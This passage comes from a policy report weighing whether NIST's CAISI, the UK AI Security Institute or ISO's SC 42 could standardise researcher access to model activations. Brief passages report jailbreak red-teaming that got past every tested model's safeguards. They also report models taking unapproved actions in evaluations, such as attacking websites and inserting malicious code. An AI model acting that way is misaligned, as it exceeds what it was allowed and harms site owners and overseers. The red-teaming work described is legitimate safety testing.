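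A host could store the right answers to a published list of prompts and return them without running anything. Evaluations have a similar problem, because developers can train on test data that they have seen. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed to deal with this, called the AI Technology Evaluation, which belongs to its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to CAISI. NIST describes it as a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers, meaning that the organiser keeps the test data from developers. The testbed will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

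The testbed would not itself serve as a research interface, because it hides the test from the model's developer, while a research interface has to protect the model from the researcher. Its method could still strengthen the conformance test. If NIST sent each host new, unpublished prompts, a host could not rely on stored answers. The host would see the prompts on arrival, so NIST would need a new set for every test, but almost any text would do.

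| Route | Who controls the final text | What it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | NIST | Shared vocabulary, security rules for access, conformance test |
| Zero draft | A formal standards committee | Shared vocabulary and general requirements |
| Convening | The companies and projects that take part | Technical specification and reference implementation |

A guideline could in principle contain the technical specification too. NIST's encryption standards specify algorithms down to the bit. But to specify a research interface, NIST would need engineers who know how developers serve closed models, and CAISI is the only part of NIST that regularly deals with closed frontier models.

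### What CAISI has learned from closed models

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to renegotiated terms in May 2026. By then the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes tests before release, in classified environments, on models with reduced or removed safeguards.

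This experience is useful for setting the access conditions, because CAISI's staff have had to settle who may see an unreleased model, where the test runs and which filters are off. It is less useful for the technical specification. The article describes tests of capabilities and national security risks, which mostly need prompts and outputs, and does not mention activations. Forty such evaluations would teach the staff little about what happens when a server caches part of a computation.

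A smaller agreement may be more useful to outside researchers. On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing on data its owner will not share. The two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). They will use OpenMined's PySyft, which sends the researcher's code to the data instead of the data to the researcher.

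For the researcher with 1,000 statements, this might work as follows. Developer A gives her a file of made-up activations in the right format, and she uses it to write the code for her probe. She submits the code, A's staff read it, and A runs it on the real activations and returns only the probe's accuracy. She then sends the same code to developer B, which also runs it and returns the accuracy. Her results are comparable, and neither developer has exported real activations.

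The code review still takes some care, because a dishonest researcher could write a program that hides an activation in the last digits of the "accuracy". A would want to round the result and limit how often she can request one. The reviewer would also see her research plan, as with session logs. A CAISI guideline could help with conditions like these, because the centre would have tried them out.

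CAISI may take a while. Its partnership with Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, dates from February 2025 and produced its first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions, in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). At the same pace, the OpenMined agreement would produce its first result in late 2027. The OpenMined announcement covers measuring productivity and other effects of AI, not interpretability, so somebody would have to ask for a trial with activations.

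### Money, law and the White House

CAISI's political position was weak by July 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for the year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. CAISI could still afford a drafting team for a research interface. Five engineers at, say, $300,000 each with overheads would cost $1.5 million a year, a tenth of the budget. But the drafting work would compete with model testing for the same few people.

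No law defines CAISI's role, and neither the government nor developers have to listen to it. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff, who include the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, as some of the best in Washington. But they had little say when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before.

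In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly, it seems, because he had worked at Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

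In November he was still serving in an acting role. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

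The report also said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI has stopped publishing model assessments, but it and NIST published guidance in both October and November. The distinction is fairly important for a research interface, because publishing a vocabulary or a data format wouldn't embarrass anyone. A conformance test would be more awkward, because a finding that a developer's interface returned the wrong activations would look a lot like the assessments that the administration has stopped CAISI from publishing.

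Meanwhile, the government has been building a separate system for its own access. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of models above a secret threshold are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing partners.

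On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not release the document, the measures or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework may contain access rules that a research interface could copy, but without the document, outsiders can't tell whether it does and researchers can't build experiments on it.

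The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, is another centre of authority. It has 120 days, or until about February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The director of national intelligence leads it, and the members named in Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. If national-security officials take charge of AI standards, they are likely to care more about keeping a model's weights safe than about letting academics study its activations.

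Even so, demand for common access terms is growing. In December the developers that had signed the voluntary White House Accord promised to have outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Those auditors will need access, and each developer will again decide what form it takes.

Congress could make CAISI's position more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that the House science committee advanced in June, would put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, the bill would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have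 it license the organisations that audit models. Neither appears to have become law.

The move would give CAISI authority over auditors, and perhaps over their terms of access. But CAISI would no longer be in the same agency as the people who write vocabularies and run conformance tests, which would be a disadvantage for a research interface.

Developers seem content with CAISI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that it was "the right institutional home" for evaluation within government. A competent government tester is also in the public interest, so this support isn't evidence of capture. But CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer that disliked a draft clause of the standard could make CAISI's testing harder, and the centre has no legal power to compel cooperation.

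### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST has had serious trouble before with a standard that relied on an interested party. In 2006 it published four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number s means adding it to itself s times. Given a point P and the result sP, nobody knows a practical way to find s. The standard supplies two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it does two things:

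1. It replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.
2. It calculates sQ with the new s and outputs the x-coordinate, leaving out the first 16 bits.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number e for which P = eQ. She takes one output and tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, about half of which give a point on the curve. One of these points is sQ. She multiplies each of them by e, and for the right one

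e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. She can use a little more output to identify the right candidate, and from then on she can predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys.

P was a well-known point, but the standard did not say where Q came from. Whoever chose Q could have chosen it so as to know e. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007, and other researchers had already found that the output was not quite random. NIST kept the method. The standard's appendix allowed users to generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the supplied points.

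In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. That month NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator it had standardized, and it later removed the generator from its guidance. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knew e, the secret number that would have let it predict the generator's output.

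An outside panel reviewed the affair for NIST's advisory committee in 2014. It faulted NIST for relying too heavily on the NSA's expertise and recommended that the agency hire more cryptographers and work more closely with outside ones. The panel said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to judge that advice and reject it. In 2016 NIST published a formal process for its cryptographic standards that committed it to transparency, balance and public review. It also chose its next major encryption methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers, through an open international competition that took almost eight years. It had chosen earlier standards the same way.

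In setting a standard for research interfaces, developers would be in the position the NSA was in in 2006, because they know the most about the subject and have an interest in the outcome. Public comment alone would not be enough protection. Cryptographers spotted the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST went ahead anyway. They could spot it only because all the mathematics was in the published standard. Outsiders could not check a developer's claim that a certain call would reveal its weights in the same way, because the evidence is on the developer's own servers.

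The unexplained point Q also suggests that every number in the standard should come with a published derivation. A developer might ask for a limit of 5,000 statements on any similarity table that leaves its machines. It could have a good reason, because a table with more statements than the model's width reveals that width. Anyone can check this on an open-weight model. If the developer asks for a limit of 50 and says only that its security team prefers it, NIST should leave the number out.

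NIST's 2016 process covers cryptography, so NIST would have to choose to apply the same rules to a research interface. It would also need staff who can judge developers' claims. CAISI has some of these people, and its testing agreements give them a chance to check a developer's claims on the developer's own model. They would still need the developer to give them access and the White House to let them publish their findings.

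## Could the UK AI Security Institute set it?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same job for the British government as CAISI does for the American one, but it has more money and still publishes what it finds. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it to stress risks such as crime, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

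AISI is a research body with no regulatory powers, so it can't order a developer to hand over a model or make anyone follow a standard. It tests models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, and had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

That leaves AISI with two ways to set a standard for research interfaces. It can publish working software and hope that everyone uses it, or it can agree on a text with similar institutes in other countries. It has done both for ordinary testing.

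### Money and testing record

Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Six times CAISI's $15 million is $90 million, which roughly matches the £66 million a year reported by the Greek news site Reporter.gr in *ΗΠΑ*. The five-engineer drafting team would take a tenth of CAISI's budget but less than 2% of AISI's.

AISI also has a strong testing record. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, so the public record may understate its work. AISI's testers also timed how long they took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models,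 but the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

This is good preparation for writing access conditions, and AISI has said what access it needs. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name, lists a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tuning, regular talks with the developer's own testers, and enough time. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, that is AL1 plus the fine-tuning from AL2, and the list doesn't include activations.

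AISI also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, so that it would not have to reveal its full methods. But session logging is one of the security controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend. A standard could require the host to log the number and type of calls but not the prompts. AISI would be writing such a clause partly for its own use. As a government tester with its own secure systems, it can also make promises that a university researcher can't.

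### Reading activations with vLLM-Lens

AISI has since moved into model internals. In 2026, vLLM-Lens appeared on the same British government software account that hosts AISI's testing framework, Inspect. It is a plug-in for vLLM, open-source software that runs language models for many users at once. The user adds a field named "output_residual_stream" to an ordinary request, listing the layers they want, and receives those layers' activations along with the text. Another field steers the model by adding a chosen set of numbers to the residual stream.

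The plug-in keeps one customer's data from being sent to another, which every host of a research interface would need to do. vLLM processes tokens from several requests together to use its chips efficiently. If the researcher's 12-token statement is in the same batch as a stranger's 500-token question, the model computes activations for all 512 tokens at once, and the host has to return only her 12 rows. vLLM-Lens finds those rows by reading vLLM's own record of where each request starts and ends.

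The release post, *vLLM-Lens*, also reports that saving one layer's activations for every token made vLLM about 20% slower on 1,000 prompts to an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. If a developer claimed that returning activations would double its costs, a committee could compare the claim with this figure. The slowdown could well be larger elsewhere, because the test covered one model and one layer, on a cluster for which the plug-in had been optimised.

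Model size is no longer much of an obstacle. The makers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes. The researcher with 1,000 statements wants to do something very similar.

vLLM-Lens is incomplete as a draft specification, though. It covers only the residual stream, so it can't return neuron outputs or attention patterns. *vLLM-lens*, the plug-in's page on the Python software index PyPI, shows how to request layers by number but not whether the numbering starts at zero. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes a competing plug-in for the same serving software, which can also read attention statistics and use them to detect hidden instructions in a prompt. If two plug-ins for one program don't share a way to request internals, developers with their own private software are unlikely to arrive at one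 without coordinating.

Users can install vLLM-Lens only on machines they control, with models whose weights they have. The tool is good evidence that people working with AISI understand how to get activations out of serving software, but it is not evidence that AISI has ever read the activations of a closed model.

### How Inspect spread

Inspect is the best reason to think that AISI could spread a common format without a formal standard. AISI released it as open-source software in May 2024. In Inspect, a test is called a task, and it combines three parts, as the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* explains:

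- The dataset is usually a table of inputs with the correct answers or instructions for grading.
- The solver is the series of steps that produces an answer. The simplest one sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, while others have the model criticise its own answer or use tools.
- The scorer grades the result by comparing text, asking another model or following some other rule.

If the researcher only wanted to know whether two models can tell true statements from false ones, her dataset would be the 1,000 statements with their labels. The solver would send the model each statement with the question "Is this true?", and the scorer would check the reply against the label. To switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, she would install Anthropic's software package, supply a different API key and change the model's name in one command. Inspect handles the differences between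 the two APIs. Because the parts are separate, she could also use another team's scorer with her own dataset.

Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, other governments use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code to it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A companion collection has over 200 ready-made tests. Anthropic and Transluce have made tools that work with Inspect.

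Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the reasons for switching. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests into the formats its partners used, and it hoped that other evaluators would settle on Inspect too. The costs were weeks of conversion work, less control over design and a longer wait for new features. In practice the wait was short, as Inspect's team delivered many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. No standards committee works at that speed. (Researchers who need to repeat an experiment a year later may prefer something that changes less often.)

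AISI's playbook announcement lists interpretability tools among Apollo's reasons for choosing Inspect, but Apollo wrote in its own post only that it expected Inspect to add them. vLLM-Lens now partly meets that expectation.

Inspect could spread this way because model developers didn't have to do anything. They already sold text access to their models through APIs, and Inspect's programmers wrote the code that translates between those APIs. To add a new model, a programmer writes a small component that mainly sends a prompt and returns the reply. Anyone with an API key can do that without asking the developer.

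Nobody outside a developer can write the equivalent for activations, because the developer's servers don't return them. The developer would have to change its serving software and accept some risk to its weights. It also has less to gain from this than from making its model easy to test, which helps sell the model, because few customers choose a model based on whether outsiders can read its residual stream.

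Inspect might still make the change easier. vLLM-Lens works as a model provider within Inspect, so the researcher can write her whole experiment today and try it on an open-weight model. If developers A and B built interfaces that accepted the same fields, she could run it on their models with few changes. The developers would have a working example to copy and a group of researchers with code ready to run. NIST could pay for a reference implementation, but AISI already has the beginnings of one.

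### The International Network

AISI's other route is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its members have since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024, and the UK coordinates it for 2026.

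In February 2026 the Network published its members' points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, report their methods so others can repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled how much evaluators should disclose, what to prioritise when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, whether every test needs a theory of how harm would occur, or how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it.

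By July, three institutes had each published a paper on one of these questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's paper, for example, argues for as much openness as possible, except about material such as dangerous datasets and ways to break safeguards.

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also finished their first guidance document that month, *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators and covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people.

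The document sets no access requirements for developers. It says evaluators should record which version of the model they tested, which company served it, what settings they used, and whether the safeguards were on. It doesn't set a minimum testing period, request fine-tuning access or an unfiltered model, or mention activations. AISI's own early list went much further, probably because this guidance is meant for newcomers running ready-made tests, most of which need only an ordinary API.

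Some of it would still be useful for a research interface. The members warn that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that replies can vary even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely token, partly because of how servers batch requests. Activations can vary for the same reason, so the specification's tolerance between runs has to allow for it. The glossary defines 27 terms, and a second edition could add "residual stream" and "white-box access".

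The Network finished a document about seven months after its December 2025 meeting in San Diego. That is fast for ten members, though having NIST's existing guidance to build on helped. They plan to focus next on AI agents, so someone would have to propose model internals as a topic.

Most countries are not members of the Network, including China, where companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek develop some of the strongest open-weight models. This is a weakness in a forum for a worldwide standard, and Fort found the same weakness in small groups of allied governments. The Network would fail the WTO's openness test, although non-members can use its guidance.

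### No vote for outsiders

AISI alone is even less representative. It answers to British ministers, and other countries have no vote in it. In September 2026, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a requested meeting. The government also refuses to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

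Inspect is open source, which partly makes up for this. The researcher can read all of its code and propose a change from any country. If the maintainers turn her down, the licence lets her copy the code and change it herself. But she can't make developers adopt her copy, and if several versions competed, there would no longer be a standard.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between countries and called for a single set of global principles and standards. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A data format for activations could draw the same objection, even though it isn't worldwide regulation.

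### When access stops

AISI's agreements are voluntary, and a launch in September 2026 showed how little they guarantee. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

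Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies".

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, replied to the first episode in a letter to Parliament, writing that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of the American policy. When a reporter asked whether it would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone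 else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Without access, AISI could still publish a specification and working code, but it could not check whether a closed model's interface returns the right activations. AISI could write the test software, and CAISI could run it on American models. The two already have an agreement to share research and model testing.

### Independence from developers

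AISI's main budget is public money, so it doesn't need contracts from the companies it tests. But the ministers who fund it also want those companies to invest in Britain. The press release that announced AISI's new name in 2025 also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives the institute influence but makes it harder to keep testing the companies separate from courting their investment.

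AISI's defenders can cite its publications as evidence that developers don't control it. According to Reporter.gr, AISI announced in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. An institute under the developers' control would probably not have announced this.

Reporting a finding is easier than imposing a requirement, though. The government described AISI's main public report as "not intended to make policy recommendations", and in its early years the institute thought the science too young for evaluations to certify a model as safe. That objection needn't apply to a conformance test, since checking a data format is much simpler than certifying safety. A clause requiring every host to return activations would be a bigger step, because AISI would be demanding something burdensome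 from companies that can stop sharing their models with it.

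## Could ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 set it?

SC 42 gives other countries a vote, which AISI can't. It is the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC are private organisations in Geneva whose standards range from screw threads to JPEG images.

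By September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating countries and 26 observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). About a third were developing countries. An American chairs the committee, and one of its five working groups is led by China, which the International Network of safety institutes does not include.

Other international bodies write AI standards, but Fort considers them less promising. Participants in the IEEE, an engineers' association, come disproportionately from the United States. Critics say the procedures of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, are loose enough to let political proposals through.

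### Who votes

Each country has one vote, which belongs to its national standards body, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in Britain. The national body runs a "mirror committee", where companies, universities and officials agree on the country's position. It also nominates experts to the working groups that write the drafts.

ISO doesn't pay these experts, so many of them are employees of companies that can spare the time. SC 42 had more than 800 experts in 2025, and its business plan lists "call fatigue" among the committee's problems. Fort adds that the national bodies mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and rely on domestic stakeholders for it, which she says could lead to industry capture.

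The researcher with 1,000 statements has no vote. She can apply to join her country's mirror committee, or wait to comment until the enquiry stage, when ISO requires national bodies to show the draft to "the widest possible range of national stakeholders". Her comment then reaches SC 42 only if her national body passes it on. If SC 42 breaks its own rules, she has to persuade her national body to appeal.

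Each country has one vote, so an American developer can't easily win by dominating the American delegation. But a large technology company has offices in dozens of countries and can join a mirror committee in each.

### From proposal to publication

An international standard normally goes through five drafting and voting stages:

| Stage | Who decides | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| New-work proposal | Participating members | A majority, normally in a 12-week ballot, and at least five members who promise experts |
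| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee draft | Participating members | Consensus, normally after eight weeks for comments |
| Enquiry draft | All national members | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national members | The same two thresholds, in an eight-week ballot |

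The enquiry stage takes 20 weeks, eight for translation and 12 for voting, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training document from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge. A committee can skip the committee draft if the text is mature, and normally skips the final draft if the enquiry draft passes.

Abstentions don't count towards either threshold. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted yes or no, a standard for research interfaces would need 33 votes in favour, and 17 no votes could block it. If 20 members abstained, ten no votes could block it. National bodies with no expertise in model internals might well abstain, which would give more weight to the votes of bodies with strong views.

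The committee stage matters more than the table suggests, because consensus in ISO means the absence of sustained opposition from any important group with a stake in the standard. A few determined delegations can therefore hold up a clause long before a vote.

### A proposal in January 2027

Until recently, ISO committees chose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project. ISO (2026) announced in a May 2026 letter that the tracks would end on 5 October. Every project now has 36 months to reach approval, and an international standard may get one extension of up to 12 months. Projects that miss the limit are cancelled automatically.

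If a national body proposed a standard for research interfaces in January 2027, SC 42 could register the project in April, after a 12-week ballot. Under the old rules, the publication deadline would have been October 2028, April 2029 or April 2030, depending on the track. Under the new rule, if the time limit still runs from registration, members would have to approve the text by April 2030, or by April 2031 with the extension, and publication would follow a little later.

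Another ISO committee's plan suggests when the steps in between might happen. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) extended the revision of a trade-data standard from 24 months to 36, after the project leader judged 24 insufficient. If SC 42 kept to the same intervals, it would circulate a committee draft in August 2028 and an enquiry draft in March 2029, and publish the standard in April 2030. TC 154 was revising an existing standard, so it had a text to start from.

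A committee may still finish early. The old 18-month track suited drafts that were nearly ready when submitted, and such drafts can move just as fast under the new limit. ISO also now allows the first ballot to be shortened from 12 weeks to eight.

The new rules help more with amendments. From May 2027, each published standard will have a "stability date", and the committee will decide when to review the text instead of following ISO's usual review cycle. But an amendment still has to go through an enquiry. If that still takes 20 weeks, adding a new kind of layer within six months would leave about six weeks for everything else.

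The list of layers and activation types might work better as a database. The directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) include a procedure for standards in database form. IEC already maintains a collection of graphical symbols this way and can add one symbol without revising the rest. SC 42 could keep "residual stream" and related terms in a similar database.

### How long the projects really take

The meeting records on the committee's page (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024) show when SC 42 agreed to start several projects. The business plan gives most of the publication dates.

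| Project | Start | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for certification bodies (42006) | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |
| Treatment of unwanted bias (TS 12791) | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 |
| Impact assessment (42005) | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 |
| Management systems (42001) | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 |
| Explainability (TS 6254) | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 |

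Each project is timed from the meeting at which SC 42 agreed to hold the first ballot, except 42001, which is timed from the approval of its project plan. ISO counts from official registration, which comes a few months after the agreement to hold a ballot, so most of these projects took slightly less time by its measure. The median is 37 months. At that pace, a standard for the research interface would be finished in February 2030. The project on explainability, the subject closest to model internals, took almost five years.

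The table also leaves out unfinished work. SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to hold a ballot on verifying and validating AI systems, and the document was still a draft in June 2026, 50 months later.

The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 shows that an outside deadline doesn't necessarily help. In May 2023 the European Commission requested standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025 to support the EU's AI Act, and JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 its parent organisations had a small group of experts take over drafting six late standards, and allowed texts that passed their enquiry to skip the final vote. Their new target was the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after the original deadline.

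The comparison is a little unfair to SC 42, because JTC 21 had to turn legal duties about safety and fundamental rights into technical requirements, and defining a data format is a much narrower job. But companies wanted the European standards, because following them would make it easier to show compliance with the law. Developers have no such reason to hurry a standard that opens their models to outsiders.

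### What SC 42 has published so far

In June 2026, ISO's catalogue for SC 42 listed 43 published documents and 49 under way. None of the titles mentions frontier models, general-purpose models or access to model internals. But the 2025 business plan mentions a "potential AGI related topic" among work at least five years away.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A developer can be certified without letting any outsider look inside a model, because the certificate covers the organisation's management system.

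ISO/IEC 22989 is more useful because it defines AI terms for other standards to use. By June 2026, an amendment on generative AI had completed its enquiry stage and a second amendment had just started. SC 42 could add definitions of "activation" and "white-box access" to the second amendment if a national body proposed them in time. This would be much quicker than starting a new standard.

The AI testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, is the obvious place to look for access conditions. Its published part is an overview of testing. The Serbian standards body, ISS, describes Part 7, on red teaming, as "technology-agnostic guidance" in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. Part 7 became a registered project in April 2025 and was still at that stage 14 months later. Part 8 covers systems that take a text prompt and return text. ISO's summary of Part 8 lists red teaming among the methods and doesn't mention activations.

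Two other projects could help with details. A draft on AI system logging was close to publication in June 2026 and might supply terms for recording a research session. Work on a framework for describing machine-learning models had just begun. If the framework included the number and width of a model's layers, a research interface could refer to it instead of defining its own description.

SC 42's documents tend to be general. Its guidelines on evaluating the quality of AI systems, for example, leave out exact metrics and thresholds because these depend on the system, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 5471* (2024). NIST took much the same approach in its zero draft on AI testing.

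But ISO and IEC can standardise software in great detail. SC 29, a sister committee of SC 42, is responsible for JPEG and MPEG, and MPEG standards often come with reference software and conformance tests. In 2022 SC 29 published ISO/IEC 15938-17, a format for compressing the parameters of neural networks. The format doesn't give anyone access to a closed model, but SC 29 dealt with tensors (arrays of numbers), precision and exact file formats in developing it. A joint project of the two committees would be better placed to write the technical specification than SC 42 alone.

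### SPDX and the faster route

A specification doesn't have to start inside ISO. For years JTC 1 let outside organisations submit finished texts as Publicly Available Specifications. The route had four steps:

1. The organisation applied for recognition as a submitter. JTC 1's national members examined how open it was, how it handled patents and copyright, and whether it would help maintain the text.
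2. It submitted the specification with a report explaining how the text met JTC 1's criteria, including its quality and the consensus behind it.
3. National bodies voted on the text, with the same two thresholds as for any enquiry draft.
4. If they had objections, the submitter and the national bodies tried to resolve them before publication.

SPDX, short for Software Package Data Exchange, took this route. An SPDX file lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions and licences. A company can search it to check whether its product contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, released the first version of SPDX in 2011.

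In 2020 JTC 1 recognised the Joint Development Foundation, an affiliate of the Linux Foundation, as a submitter. The foundation submitted SPDX 2.2.1, which became ISO/IEC 5962 in August 2021, little more than a year after the recognition. But SPDX had by then been in development and use for about a decade, so national bodies could judge a format that companies already relied on, and its developers had already fixed many of its mistakes.

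SPDX also shows the drawback of having two publishers. The project released version 3.0 in April 2024, when the ISO edition still described 2.2.1. If the same thing happened with a research interface, one developer might follow the ISO edition and another the newer version. A researcher could then get incompatible files from two compliant developers, unless the standard required each host to declare its version.

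Since October 2026 a new "Adoption Process" has replaced this route and a similar one called the fast track. The directives now have one procedure for committees and liaison organisations, which are outside bodies with a formal link to a committee, and another for "Recognized Submitters". (ISO also uses the name Publicly Available Specification for a type of document that its own committees write.)

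ISO lists MLCommons and the Partnership on AI among SC 42's liaison organisations. MLCommons produces AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI is a non-profit that several large technology companies founded. Either might be able to propose a research interface through the new process. The Joint Development Foundation could be another channel if it keeps its status.

If an eligible organization submitted a finished specification in January 2027, the 20 weeks for translation and voting would end in early June, and the standard could be published around the end of the year. That assumes ballots of the same length as before and no serious objections. But nobody has a finished specification, and the adoption route doesn't produce one. This route also moves the risk of capture to whoever writes the text, because national bodies see it only when it is nearly complete.

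### The fight over OOXML

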